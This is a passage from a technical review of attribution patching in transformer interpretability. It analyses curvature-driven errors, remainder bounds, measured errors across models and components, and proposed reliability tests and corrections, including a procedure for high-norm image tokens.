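d²M/dz² = m″ · f′(z)² + m′ · f″(z).

The local curvature f″ contributes to the curvature of M only through the product m′f″, where m′ is the slope of M with respect to the neuron's output. If two neurons both have an f″ of 0.5, but m′ is 2 for one and −0.01 for the other, f″ contributes 1 to the curvature of M for the first and −0.005 for the second. The factor of 2 to 66 therefore partly reflects the scale of M and would change if one measured M in different units.

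Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network and that nonlinearity at the patched component matters little. Their results for neurons in Pythia-410M make this doubtful. The gradient estimate had a median error of 35.2 percent when they patched a neuron's input, but only 4.3 percent when they patched its output. Replacing a neuron's input has the same true effect as replacing its output with the corresponding value, and both changes pass through the same later layers. The only extra step for the input is f, so f probably causes most of the error there. The failed correction shows only that f″ is useless without m′.

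A residual-stream vector has no activation function. The closest equivalent to f is the normalisation at the start of the next block, whose second derivative has a simple formula. That formula has the same limitation as f″, because the effect on M also depends on how the later layers respond to the normalised vector. The Hessian-vector product accounts for both the normalisation and the later layers.

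### How quickly the curvature changes

The cubic bound on the remainder depends on L₃, which limits how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. Zhang and Wang estimated it for every attention head in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B on 20 prompts. For each head and prompt, they computed the product H(a + tδ)δ at the start, the middle and the end of the patch. They then calculated

‖H(a + t₂δ)δ − H(a + t₁δ)δ‖ / ((t₂ − t₁)‖δ‖²)

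for each half of the path and kept the larger of the two values. The true L₃ is at least this large, since the Hessian may change faster in other directions or between the three points.

They put this estimate into the bound L₃‖δ‖³/6 and compared the result with the actual remainder, the error left after the quadratic correction.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of head and prompt | 2,877 | 4,152 |
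| Median patch size | 0.73 | 4.81 |
| Median estimate of L₃ | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |
| Largest estimate of L₃ | 4.9 | 0.70 |
| Median bound | 0.00011 | 0.0040 |
| Median actual remainder | 0.00002 | 0.00035 |
| Share of pairs where the bound held | 82.4% | 95.0% |
| Median ratio of bound to remainder | 3.4 | 7.6 |

With the true L₃, the bound would hold for every pair. It fails for 17.6 percent of pairs in GPT-2 because the estimates of L₃ are too low, unless rounding explains some of the failures. Failures are especially common in the first layer, where the median L₃ is 0.065. The median falls to between 0.001 and 0.002 in the middle layers and 0.0001 in the last layer. Zhang and Wang attribute this decline to later patches passing through fewer remaining layers, and so fewer nonlinear steps.

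Gemma-2-2B does not follow this pattern. Its median L₃ stays between about 0.0001 and 0.0009 throughout the network, with isolated high values in layers 3 and 7. Zhang and Wang suggest that the model's different attention and MLP design spreads nonlinearity more evenly across layers, but they did not test this.

These estimates cannot be applied directly to large residual-stream patches. With Gemma-2-2B's median L₃ of 0.0002 and a patch of length 500, the bound would allow a remainder of about 4,200. The metric in these experiments was the correct token's log-probability, for which a change of even 10 is very large. L₃ could also be much smaller or larger at a high-norm position, because the third derivative of normalisation scales as 1/‖x‖³. This derivative is tiny while the vector is long and grows rapidly if the patch shortens the vector.

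Three points may be too few to detect such a change. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a patch from (100, 0) to (0, 1) does most of its turning in the last 1 percent of the path. For the second output coordinate, the three-point method estimates the fastest change in curvature at about 20,000, while the true maximum is about 1.9 million. The bound still holds because it allows a remainder of more than 3,000 and the actual remainder is just under 1.

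## Measured errors across components, models and patch sizes

Curvature at the expansion point gives only part of the error. To measure all of it, researchers run activation patching on the same components and compare the results with the gradient-based estimates. Some compare the ranking of components and others the size of each effect, and the same estimates can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

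### Edges in a small model

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made an early numerical comparison in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They patched edges, where an edge is one component's contribution to another's input, such as what a head in layer 2 receives from a head in layer 0. They tested a four-layer transformer without MLPs that completes docstrings, the descriptions programmers write for Python functions.

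The estimates matched the exact effects poorly, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took to mean that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

The slope of 0.531 for predicting exact effects from estimates does not support this conclusion. If both lines are ordinary least-squares fits, the slope for predicting estimates from exact effects is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.27/0.531 ≈ 0.51. By the same reasoning, this would suggest that the estimates are about half the size of the exact effects. Both slopes are low because the correlation is weak. The two sets of scores have almost the same spread, so the estimates were inaccurate but not too large overall.

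For one edge with an unusually large estimate, Syed and colleagues moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value in small steps and recorded the metric, g(t), along the patch. The curve was concave, rising fastest at the start and then flattening, so the gradient predicted too large an increase. Since the model has no MLPs, the curvature must come from attention or normalisation.

Other outlying edges had similar curves. They started at the embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to each token and position before the first layer. Syed and colleagues suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model, much as Nanda had argued about the first MLP layer.

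The estimates still helped find circuits, the small sets of components that perform a task. On two of three tasks, keeping the edges with the largest estimates recovered the known circuit better than Automated Circuit Discovery, a slower method that uses exact patches.

### Typical errors by component

Zhang and Wang measured errors for several types of component in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used three kinds of prompt:

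- a name task like Nanda's, with the names swapped in the corrupted version;
- a year task, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a later year;
- factual statements for the model to complete.

For the year and factual tasks, they corrupted a prompt by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one from the model's vocabulary. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the median relative error (in percent) of uncorrected attribution patching over all combinations of component and prompt.

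| Component | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 5.1 | 4.1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B: 5.4; Gemma-2-2B: 7.4 |
| Neuron, after its activation function | – | 4.3 | Pythia-2.8B: 6.2 |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 32.8 | 35.2 | Pythia-2.8B: 35.4 |
| Residual stream | 42.1 | 45.4 | – |
| Output of a whole MLP | – | – | Qwen2.5-1.5B: 45.6 |

Errors for the same component are similar across models, but they differ by up to a factor of eleven between components. The gap between heads and the residual stream is far larger than the statistical uncertainty. The gap between the residual stream and neurons before their activation function is less certain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly in GPT-2.

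The paper does not state what it divides each error by, and the choice can change the reported percentage greatly. If the true effect is 0.765 and the estimate is 0.174, the error is 77 percent of the true effect but 340 percent of the estimate.

The choice of metric mattered less. For 128 neurons in layer 23 of Pythia-410M, patched before their activation function, the median error was 33.3 percent for a raw logit, 38.9 percent for a logit difference and 40.9 percent for log-probability. Layer 23 is the model's last layer, so after these neurons the signal passes only through the final normalisation and a linear step to the logits. Errors this large so close to the output support the view that the neurons' own activation function causes most of the error. Kramár and colleagues patched neurons after this function to make the response more linear.

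### Errors at the most important heads

A median error of 4 or 5 percent describes a typical head, and most heads have little effect on a given task. Zhang and Wang also report the average absolute error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects across all components. Without correction, these errors are much larger.

| Model | Name task | Year task | Factual completion |
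|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1 | 44.1 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | – | 41.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 7.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 19.5 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8 |

In Pythia-410M, the median head had an error of 4.1 percent on factual prompts, while the five most important heads had an average error of 68.7 percent of the range. The two percentages have different denominators, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. The range is usually at least as large as any single effect, so dividing each error by the head's own effect instead would normally raise the second figure.

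The 7.4 percent figure for Gemma-2-2B on the year task is doubtful. According to a note on the same results, the task requires each two-digit number to be a single token, but Gemma splits these numbers into several.

Errors depend more on the task than on the size of the model. Factual completion has the largest error in every model tested on it, and that error is larger in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 2-billion-parameter version.

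A few components can account for most of the total error. Zhang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 where four components produced 80 percent of it. The median error would hardly change if the errors of those four doubled.

Zhang and Wang also compared the ranking of heads by estimated effect with their ranking by true effect, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on the name task to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion. If there are no ties, the estimate puts about 68 percent of all pairs of heads in the right order in the first case and about 86 percent in the second. The ranking was best in the second case even though the error for the top five heads there was 52 percent of the range.

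### Evidence that larger patches cause larger errors

Attention heads and single neurons are small patches, while the residual stream is a large one, so the errors by component are partly consistent with patch size causing the errors. Comparing small and large patches at the same place in the network gives better evidence.

An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, so replacing the whole output is the same as replacing all the neurons at once, after their activation functions. Both changes pass through the same later layers. The median error was 4 to 6 percent for single neurons in two Pythia models and 46 percent for whole MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These measurements come from different models, but the roughly tenfold gap is far larger than the differences between models for any one component.

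In GPT-2's residual stream, the estimate appears to work much better when a patch changes only a small part of the vector. Zhang and Wang used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream at layers 5 and 9 into features and patched about 2,500 features per layer, one at a time. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. For patches to the whole residual stream, the median error was 42 percent. The comparison is rough because correlation and median error are different measures and the prompts also differed.

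Neither comparison isolates the effect of patch size, because a patch to one neuron or feature also differs in direction from a patch to the whole vector.

In Zhang and Wang's run on Pythia-1B with random-token corruption, the median error was 42.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent with activations from another prompt and 13.8 percent with zeros. They describe the random-token run as an outlier with unusually large patches, but they do not report the patch sizes.

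Another possible explanation is that the run covers whole MLP outputs or the residual stream, where errors in the other models are already between 42 and 46 percent. The run has only 320 records. Pythia-1B has 16 layers with 8 heads each, so 20 prompts would give 2,560 records for attention heads, but exactly 320 for a component with one record per layer. The paper does not say which component the run covers, so this is only a guess from the count.

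The other case is L4H11, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. On the name task, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. The gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. An experimenter who ran exact patches only on the top 20 heads by gradient estimate would have missed it.

According to Zhang and Wang, this head fits a wider pattern in which attribution patching underestimates heads with large activations, because large activations produce large patches. They don't report the head's patch size or a correlation between activation size and error. They also suggest that the head detects repeated words and that this function interacts nonlinearly with the name swap, in which case the error would be at least partly due to the patch's direction.

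### Evidence that size is not enough

Neurons patched before their activation function are the clearest counterexample. Each patch changes a single number, yet the median error is about 35 percent, and the activation function itself probably causes most of that error.

Differences in error between models do not follow patch size either. The median attention-head patch was more than six times as long in Gemma-2-2B as in GPT-2. If relative error grew in proportion to patch size, GPT-2's median error of 5.1 percent would become about 34 percent at Gemma's patch size, but the measured error in Gemma was 7.4 percent.

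The norms of the two models may not be comparable, though. Zhang and Wang patched each head's output before the projection that writes it into the residual stream. Depending on the projection, a patch with a large norm could change the residual stream a lot or a little, and the residual streams themselves may differ in norm. The relative patch size would allow a fairer comparison, but the paper does not report it.

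The cubic bound on the remainder also held more often in Gemma than in GPT-2. This is weak evidence that patch size is harmless, because a longer patch loosens the bound, and the median remainder was larger in Gemma.

Zhang and Wang predicted large errors on the name task in Pythia-410M, where they believed patches were too long for the Taylor expansion, and small errors on the same task in GPT-2. The uncorrected errors for the top five heads were similar, at 22.3 and 18.1 percent. They expected an intermediate error on Gemma-2-2B's factual task, but it was 51.7 percent. Their prediction fits the failure of the quadratic correction in Pythia-410M much better than the size of the uncorrected errors.

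The ranking of replacement methods by error also varied between models. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4 percent with random-token corruption, 16.1 percent with activations from another prompt and 18.3 percent with zeros. Zeros also caused more error than activations from another prompt on the name task in GPT-2 (13.2 versus 4.9 percent), but less in Pythia-410M (9.4 versus 13.3 percent). Without the patch norms, it is impossible to tell whether patches with larger norms had larger errors.

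Errors can be larger in later layers, even though a patch there passes through fewer nonlinear steps. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the largest errors were in layers 11 to 15 of 24. For sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, the average absolute error was about 14 times larger at layer 9 than at layer 5, a difference Zhang and Wang attribute to more features having large effects in later layers.

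To isolate the effect of patch size, an experiment must vary only the length of the patch and keep the component, prompt and direction fixed. Syed and colleagues plotted curves this way, but only for a few edges in one small model.

### Sinks, registers and image tokens

These experiments provide little evidence about high-norm positions. Zhang and Wang replace the token at position 3 or swap names later in the prompt, and all of Kramár and colleagues' prompts begin with the same special start token. The patch is therefore zero at the first position, which usually has the longest vector.

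The residual-stream results do not separate positions either. Zhang and Wang report 480 records for the 24 layers of Pythia-410M and 240 for the 12 layers of GPT-2, which is one record per layer for each of 20 prompts. They do not say whether each patch covered one position or the whole prompt. Baroni and colleagues compared total residual-stream errors over all positions in GPT-2.

A limited search found no study that measures the error of attribution patching at individual attention sinks, registers or image tokens, in either vision or multimodal models.

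*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) provides the closest comparison. It studies models that control robots using camera images and written instructions, and compares the two patching methods layer by layer. For one model, GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946. The estimates therefore rose and fell with the exact effects, but they could still be consistently too large or too small, because halving every estimate would not change the correlation.

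The estimates were less reliable for a second model, π0.5. Attribution patching predicted that directional perturbation, one type of change to the input, would have the largest positive effect of all the changes tested, but the exact effect was negative. For the other changes, the estimates were reasonably close in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* concludes that researchers should not assume the method's accuracy carries over from one architecture to another. The comparison is by layer, so it does not show whether high-norm tokens contributed to the errors.

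Other studies use exact patching in multimodal models without comparing it with a gradient estimate. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to all visual tokens before the first layer to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. Comparing exact patching with gradient estimates in this set-up would not isolate single tokens, because the noise changes all the visual tokens together.

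*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patches many tokens at once in nine models. Patching only the last token, a common approach in language models, did not work because visual information was spread across many image tokens. Patching all text tokens changed the answer in at most 2 percent of cases. In the three larger models tested, patching all image tokens recovered the full effect.

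If an effect is spread over many tokens, the error at each one is hard to measure even with exact patches. For example, if replacing all 2,304 visual tokens changes a logit difference by 5 and each token contributes equally, each contribution is about 0.002. A logit between 16 and 32 in bfloat16 can change only in steps of 0.125, so an exact patch at one token would often appear to have no effect. Zhang and colleagues use 32-bit numbers for their exact measurements, and a study of single image tokens would probably need to do the same.

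## Tests that flag untrustworthy positions

An exact patch at one position takes one forward pass and shows how wrong the gradient estimate was there. A test is worth running only if it takes less compute per position than the exact patch or gives information about many positions at once.

### Relative patch size

Attribution patching already saves the residual stream from both runs, so dividing each patch size by the norm at the expansion point requires no extra model runs.

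If the ratio is above 1, the Taylor series does not converge at the next normalisation, unless the patch is parallel to the vector. If the ratio is below 0.1, the quadratic term at that step is at most a tenth of the first-order term. Both limits follow from the geometry of a single normalisation. Nobody appears to have compared them with measured errors, so they are only warning signs.

It also helps to divide the norm of the patch by the smaller of the two vectors' norms. When an ordinary vector replaces an outlier in DINOv2 ViT-g, dividing by the norm at the expansion point gives a ratio of only about 1, even though the estimate at the normalisation step can be ten times too small. Dividing by the ordinary vector's norm gives about 10 in both patching directions.

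The saved vectors also give the exact error of the linear approximation at the next normalisation. Kramár and colleagues derive it for a normalisation without learned scales. Rescale both vectors so that the old one has length 1. Let x be the part of the new vector along the old one, and y the part at right angles to it. The distance between the estimated and the true output is then

√(2 + y² − 2(x + y²)/√(x² + y²)).

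Suppose an ordinary vector has a norm of 50, an outlier has a norm of 500, and they are at right angles. Replacing either vector with the other moves the normalised output by 1.41. The linear approximation is off by 9.06 when the outlier replaces the ordinary vector and by 1.35 when the ordinary vector replaces the outlier. If the two vectors point in the same direction, the error is zero, but a test based only on the ratio of their norms would still flag the position.

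False alarms from the ratio may be common, because a pair of unrelated images could exceed the limit at many ordinary positions too.

A position with a low ratio may still be untrustworthy, because neither number measures the effect of the network's other steps, which probably caused much of the error in Baroni and colleagues' experiment.

### Gradients at both ends of the patch

If the slope of the metric is the same before and after the patch, the curvature along the path averages zero. In the earlier notation, where g(t) is the metric after a fraction t of the patch,

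g′(1) − g′(0) = ∫₀¹ g″(t) dt.

If the curvature stays roughly constant, the difference between the gradient-times-patch estimates at the two ends is approximately δᵀHδ, and half of it approximates the error. For the logistic function with a patch of 10 from a = 1, the actual error is −1.70. Half the difference is −0.98, while the quadratic term at the expansion point is −4.54, so the two-ended check is more accurate here.

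The check fails when the response is equally flat at both ends. The logistic function has the same slope at a = −6 and a = 6, so the difference in slopes is zero even though the gradient estimate misses nearly all of the effect. The two-dimensional normalisation example has a similar problem. When the vector (100, 0) replaces (0, 1), the second output coordinate falls from 1 to 0, but its slope is 0 at the start and −0.01 at the end.

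Computing the gradient at the patched activation for one position requires patching that position and running the model forward, which already gives the exact effect. Researchers can therefore find an error without the extra backward pass, though that pass can help explain it.

A cheaper version takes the gradient from the other complete run. One extra backward pass then covers every position. But in that run every activation differs from the first run, not just the patched one. For the positions of a single layer, the difference at position i is

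δᵢ · (∇ᵢM in the other run − ∇ᵢM in this run) = Σⱼ ∫₀¹ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ dt,

with the Hessian taken along the straight line between the two runs. The sum includes interactions with every other position that changed, just as a joint Hessian-vector product does.

These interactions can cause false alarms. Let M = xy, with both positions at 0 in one run and at 1 in the other. In the first run, changing x alone has no effect, and the gradient estimate is 0. In the second run, setting x back to 0 lowers M by 1, and the estimate is −1. Both estimates are exact, but the gradients are 0 and 1, so they differ by as much as the effect in the second run.

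Interactions can also hide an error. In the earlier example, M = ½(x − y)², both gradients are zero, so the check misses the error, as a joint product does.

High-norm positions make this version harder to interpret because each long vector that appears or disappears between the two runs can change the gradient at ordinary positions.

The accuracy of the estimate may also depend on the direction of patching. On a name task, Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of attribution patching looked notably worse when patching from the clean run into the corrupted one than the reverse, and they could not satisfactorily explain why. If the two gradients disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which estimate is wrong.

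### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang propose a score that compares the quadratic term with the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate. If the score is near 1, the curvature may be enough to change the estimate's size substantially or reverse its sign. The score is divided by the estimate because dividing by the true effect would require running the exact patch.

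The score would equal the relative error, |E|/|Δ̂|, if there were no remainder. To allow for the remainder, they define a slack term,

α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|),

which is the largest remainder that the cubic bound allows, divided by the quadratic term. The error is the sum of the quadratic term and the remainder, so its size can differ from that of the quadratic term by at most a factor of α either way. Dividing by the estimate gives

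(1 − α)R ≤ |E|/|Δ̂| ≤ (1 + α)R.

For the logistic function with a patch of 0.2 from a = 1, R is 0.046 and α is 0.026. The bound puts the relative error between 4.5 and 4.7 percent, and the actual value is 4.7 percent. With a patch of 10, R is 2.3 and α is 1.5. The lower limit is negative and therefore uninformative, while the upper limit is 5.8. The actual relative error is 0.86, so the score correctly indicates a large error but overestimates its size.

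In a real network, α is usually unknown, because measurements at a few points give only a lower limit for L₃.

Compute is also a limit, because an isolated score takes longer to calculate than an exact patch. Scores from one joint product take less compute, but they can be wrong in the same ways as the gradient from the other run.

### Scores for a normalisation step

In the two-dimensional example, the score for the output coordinate that rises from 0 to 1 is 1 in both directions of patching. This flags the estimate as untrustworthy but doesn't show which way it is wrong, since it is 100 times too large in one direction and 100 times too small in the other.

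The score for this coordinate is 1 whenever the new vector is at right angles to the old one, regardless of the new vector's length. If the new vector is λ times as long as the old one, the first-order and quadratic terms both equal λ, while the true change is always 1. The table shows this toy calculation for several lengths.

| Length of new vector relative to old | Gradient estimate | True change | Score | Actual relative error |
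|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

If the two vectors are equally long, the estimate happens to be exact, and the score wrongly flags it. The score is least informative when a short vector replaces a long one. At a high-norm position, a score of 1 may accompany an error many times the size of the estimate.

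Setting only the massive activations to zero has the same effect. For the remaining channels of the start token in Llama 2 7B, the score is about 1, but the true rise is more than 200 times the estimate.

Without the small constant that prevents division by zero, the score would be undefined for a patch that shrinks the whole vector to zero, because the first and second derivatives along the patch would both be zero. The constant makes them slightly different from zero, and in exact arithmetic the score would be 1.5. But for a vector of length 2,970 with 4,096 channels and a constant of 0.00001, the first-order change is only about five billionths of the output's length. This is below the rounding error of 32-bit numbers, so the computed score could be almost anything.

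### Estimates close to zero

Even with perfect arithmetic, the score becomes very large as the estimate approaches zero. Most positions in an image probably have little effect on any one metric. A background patch with an estimate of 0.0001 and a quadratic term of 0.0001 has a score of 1, but an error of that size wouldn't matter.

If the estimate is exactly zero, Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite when deciding which components to correct. They recommend looking at the absolute error bounds instead. A researcher could follow this advice by ignoring positions whose quadratic term is below some minimum effect.

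A filter on the absolute size of the quadratic term can also discard positions on a plateau, where that term is tiny. For the logistic function from a = −15 to a = 15, the score is about 15, which is a clear warning, but the quadratic term is only about 0.0001. The filter would discard the position even though its true effect is almost 1.

An estimate can also be close to zero because two large effects cancel. Suppose a position raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient gives −0.99 for the indirect effect, an error of only 10 percent, the total estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia-12B, where two badly underestimated neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of their total effects.

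The opposite failure occurs when δᵀHδ is zero. If the estimate is nonzero, the score is then zero, and the error comes entirely from the remainder, which the score does not include. If a ReLU is inactive at the expansion point, both derivatives are zero and the score is undefined, even when the patch would activate the unit.

### How well the score predicts errors

Zhang and Wang compared the score with measured errors for 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M and found a rank correlation of 0.48. They also tested how well the score identifies errors above 50 percent. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen component with an error that large had a 70 percent chance of scoring higher than one without. Guessing would give 50 percent.

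At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40 percent of components. It caught 89 percent of the large errors (recall), and 36 percent of the flagged components had large errors (precision).

These figures imply that about 160 of every 1,000 components had large errors. The score would flag 400 components, of which about 144 had large errors, and would miss about 18 large errors among the other 600. The score is therefore fairly good for ruling out large errors, but a flag is weak evidence that a particular estimate is wrong.

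Judging by these figures, how far a score exceeds the threshold also seems to mean little. A test that only split components into these two groups, with random order inside each, would have an AUC of about 0.79, higher than the reported 0.70. Unless the figures come from different samples, large errors must have been less common among flagged components with higher scores than among those with lower scores.

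Other results in the same paper look much better. When Zhang and Wang divided components into quartiles by patch size, the AUC was above 0.97 in the upper three quartiles for every model. They report the same for quartiles by true effect. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7 percent of components, compared with 15 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

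The paper does not explain either difference. The sample of 3,600 included neurons, and neurons patched before their activation function have much larger errors than heads in this model, so a different mix of components could explain why the figure was 40 percent in one test and 7 percent in the other. The lower overall AUC might come from the smallest patches, whose estimates are most likely to be close to zero. But if large errors were spread evenly across the quartiles, the score would have to perform worse than chance on pairs that involve the smallest patches for the overall AUC to be as low as 0.70.

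The result for larger patches is only mildly encouraging for high-norm positions, because even the largest patches to heads and neurons are small compared with replacing the whole residual-stream vector at one of those positions.

The test clearly succeeds on L4H11, the GPT-2 Small head whose importance attribution patching badly underestimated. The quadratic term added 0.230 to the estimate of 0.174, giving a score of 1.32, far above the threshold. The score still understated the error, because the true effect was 0.765 and the error was therefore 3.4 times the estimate. The remainder left after adding the quadratic term was 0.361, larger than the quadratic term itself.

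### The exact response at fractions of the patch

A researcher can apply a fraction t of the patch and run the model instead of measuring derivatives. Each fraction takes one forward pass, and t = 1 gives the exact effect. The other fractions show why the estimate failed.

Applying a small fraction t of the patch tests the gradient. At t = 0.01, the metric should move by about 1 percent of the gradient-based estimate for the full patch. If it doesn't, the code may have a bug, the metric may change very abruptly near t = 0, or rounding error may have hidden the change, which is likely in 16-bit precision.

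Larger fractions show how the error grows. Define the error at fraction t as

E(t) = g(t) − g(0) − tΔ̂.

If the quadratic term dominates, E(1) is four times E(½). For the logistic function starting from a = 1, the ratio is 4.0 for a patch of 0.2 but 2.4 for a patch of 10, because the function saturates.

One ratio cannot identify the cause. From a = −6 to a = 6, the response jumps between two plateaus, but E(1)/E(½) is 2.0, which looks like saturation. Another run at t = ¼ reveals the jump, because E(½) is about 13 times E(¼).

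Evenly spaced fractions can miss the important part of the path at a high-norm position. If the old and new vectors are at right angles, the output is halfway through its turn at

t = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖a′‖).

For activations with norms of 50 and 500, the weighted original and replacement have equal norm when 0.09 of the patch is applied in one direction, or 0.91 in the other. Testing fractions of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 would cover most cases. Including the full patch, that takes six forward passes per position, so this test is practical only for a few positions.

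The intermediate vectors are mixtures that may never occur in normal use. A strange response halfway along the path explains why a local estimate fails, but it does not make the exact effect at t = 1 less valid.

### Exact patches on a sample

Exact patches at a few positions can show how accurate the estimates are at the rest, if the sample is representative. Zhang and colleagues sort components by the absolute value of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and draw the same number at random from each. In their tests on neurons, samples of 32 or 64 worked better than 16, but 128 did not consistently improve on them.

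The components with the largest estimates are, on their own, a poor sample for correcting the other estimates. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error of those components and shifted every unmeasured estimate by that amount, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and almost doubled on a name task in Gemma-2-9B.

Their analysis also shows how closely a sample determines the typical error. With n measurements, the sample's median error lies between the (½ − t) and (½ + t) quantiles of all errors with a probability of at least

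1 − 2e^(−2nt²).

For n = 64 and t = 0.17, this is about 95 percent. The sample median would then lie between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of all errors.

Rare, large errors are harder to rule out. If none of 64 sampled positions has a serious error, up to about 4.6 percent of all positions could still have one, at 95 percent confidence. In an image with 2,304 visual tokens, that is more than 100 positions. About the same number of positions are high-norm in only one of two unrelated images. A random sample of 64 would contain only about three of these high-norm positions, so it is better to treat them as a separate group and patch all of them.

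Kramár and colleagues sample differently to look for important components that the estimate missed. They set aside the components with the largest estimates (1,024 in their experiments) and patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with a small probability p, such as 0.01 or 0.03.

For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it, i₊, with the average effect of those that do not, i₋. If effects simply add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect. To test whether this effect could be as large as some value θ, they compute

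(θ − |i₊ − i₋|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋),

where s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the two groups and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of subsets. A large value makes an effect of size θ unlikely. The component with the weakest evidence against such an effect determines the result for the whole set. They then look for the smallest θ that they can still rule out at a chosen confidence level, such as 99 percent.

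In one test on Pythia-12B, the bound fell to the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, where the estimate had missed no large effects, the bound kept falling with more runs.

The method depends on effects being additive. With pairwise interactions, the expected difference is the component's own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions with all other components. If a position has an interaction of 0.001 with each of 2,303 others and p is 0.03, the bias is about 0.07. Interactions may be much stronger at high-norm positions, since Lu and colleagues found that masking the original massive image patches can make other patches massive.

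The test also assumes that the subset effects are roughly normally distributed. A few positions with very large effects could break this assumption, which is another reason to patch outliers separately. Kramár and colleagues suggest a more reliable but slower alternative, a bootstrap test, which resamples the data and does not assume a normal distribution.

For whole residual-stream vectors, the subsets should stay within one layer. If a subset includes the same position in layers 10 and 20, the later patch overwrites the earlier patch's changes at that position. But sampling subsets within one layer saves little compute. At p = 0.01, 1,000 runs include each position only about ten times, while patching every position individually would take 2,304 runs and give exact effects.

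### A procedure for one pair of images

The following procedure is an untested proposal for one layer of a model with 2,304 visual tokens, and its cut-offs are matters of judgement. It uses exact patches instead of the reliability score, which takes more compute.

1. Choose the metric, the direction of patching and the smallest effect that would matter. Run both images in 32-bit precision and save the residual stream.
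2. For every position, compute both norms, the patch size divided by the shorter norm, and the error at the next normalisation. List all positions that are high-norm in at least one image, which would be about 108 for two unrelated images.
3. Compute the gradient estimate at every position.
4. Patch all listed positions exactly, even if their estimates are close to zero. Then patch the 100 other positions with the largest estimates, and any remaining position with an unusually large error at the next normalisation.
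5. Divide the remaining positions into eight groups by the size of their estimates, and patch eight random positions from each group.
6. If any of these 64 errors is larger than the smallest effect that matters, patch more positions, beginning with the group in which the error occurred. If such errors are common, patch the whole layer.
7. Where an estimate is badly wrong and the reason matters, apply 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 percent of the patch and compare the responses.

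Without the optional patches in steps 4, 6 and 7, this takes about 270 forward passes per layer. At half a second per pass, one layer would take a little over two minutes, compared with 19 minutes to patch every position. All 32 layers would take about 70 minutes instead of ten hours.

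## Correcting or replacing the flagged estimates

A researcher who distrusts a gradient estimate can improve it with more derivatives, adjust it using errors measured elsewhere, or run the exact patch instead. Researchers have tested the corrections mostly on the small patches at attention heads and neurons.

### Adding the quadratic term

The simplest correction replaces the estimate Δ̂ with

Δ̂ + ½δᵀHδ,

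which leaves only the remainder as error. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that it reduced the median error from 35.2 to 11.7 percent for neurons patched before their activation function. For neurons patched after it, where the response was already close to linear, the error fell only from 4.3 to 4.0 percent.

The correction also reduced the median error for patches to the residual stream, from 45.4 to 13.6 percent in Pythia-410M and from 42.1 to 14.2 percent in GPT-2 Small. It can therefore work on fairly large patches, although these experiments probably left the first token unchanged.

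For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, the correction reduced the average error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was the name task in Pythia-410M, where the overshoot described earlier more than doubled the error.

The correction may improve the estimate for the typical head and still make the estimates for the most important heads worse, so a lower median error does not rule out this kind of failure. On the same task, the correction reduced the median error by 36 percent when the replacement activations came from another prompt and by 50 percent when they were zeros.

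The correction hardly changes the overall ranking of heads. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation with the true effects was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. Individual heads can still move many places. L4H11, for example, rose from 27th to 12th.

### Splitting the patch into steps

If one quadratic step overshoots, several shorter ones may not. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and computes a new gradient and a new curvature at the start of each. With aₖ = a + kδ/K, the estimate is

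Σₖ [∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], for k = 0 to K − 1.

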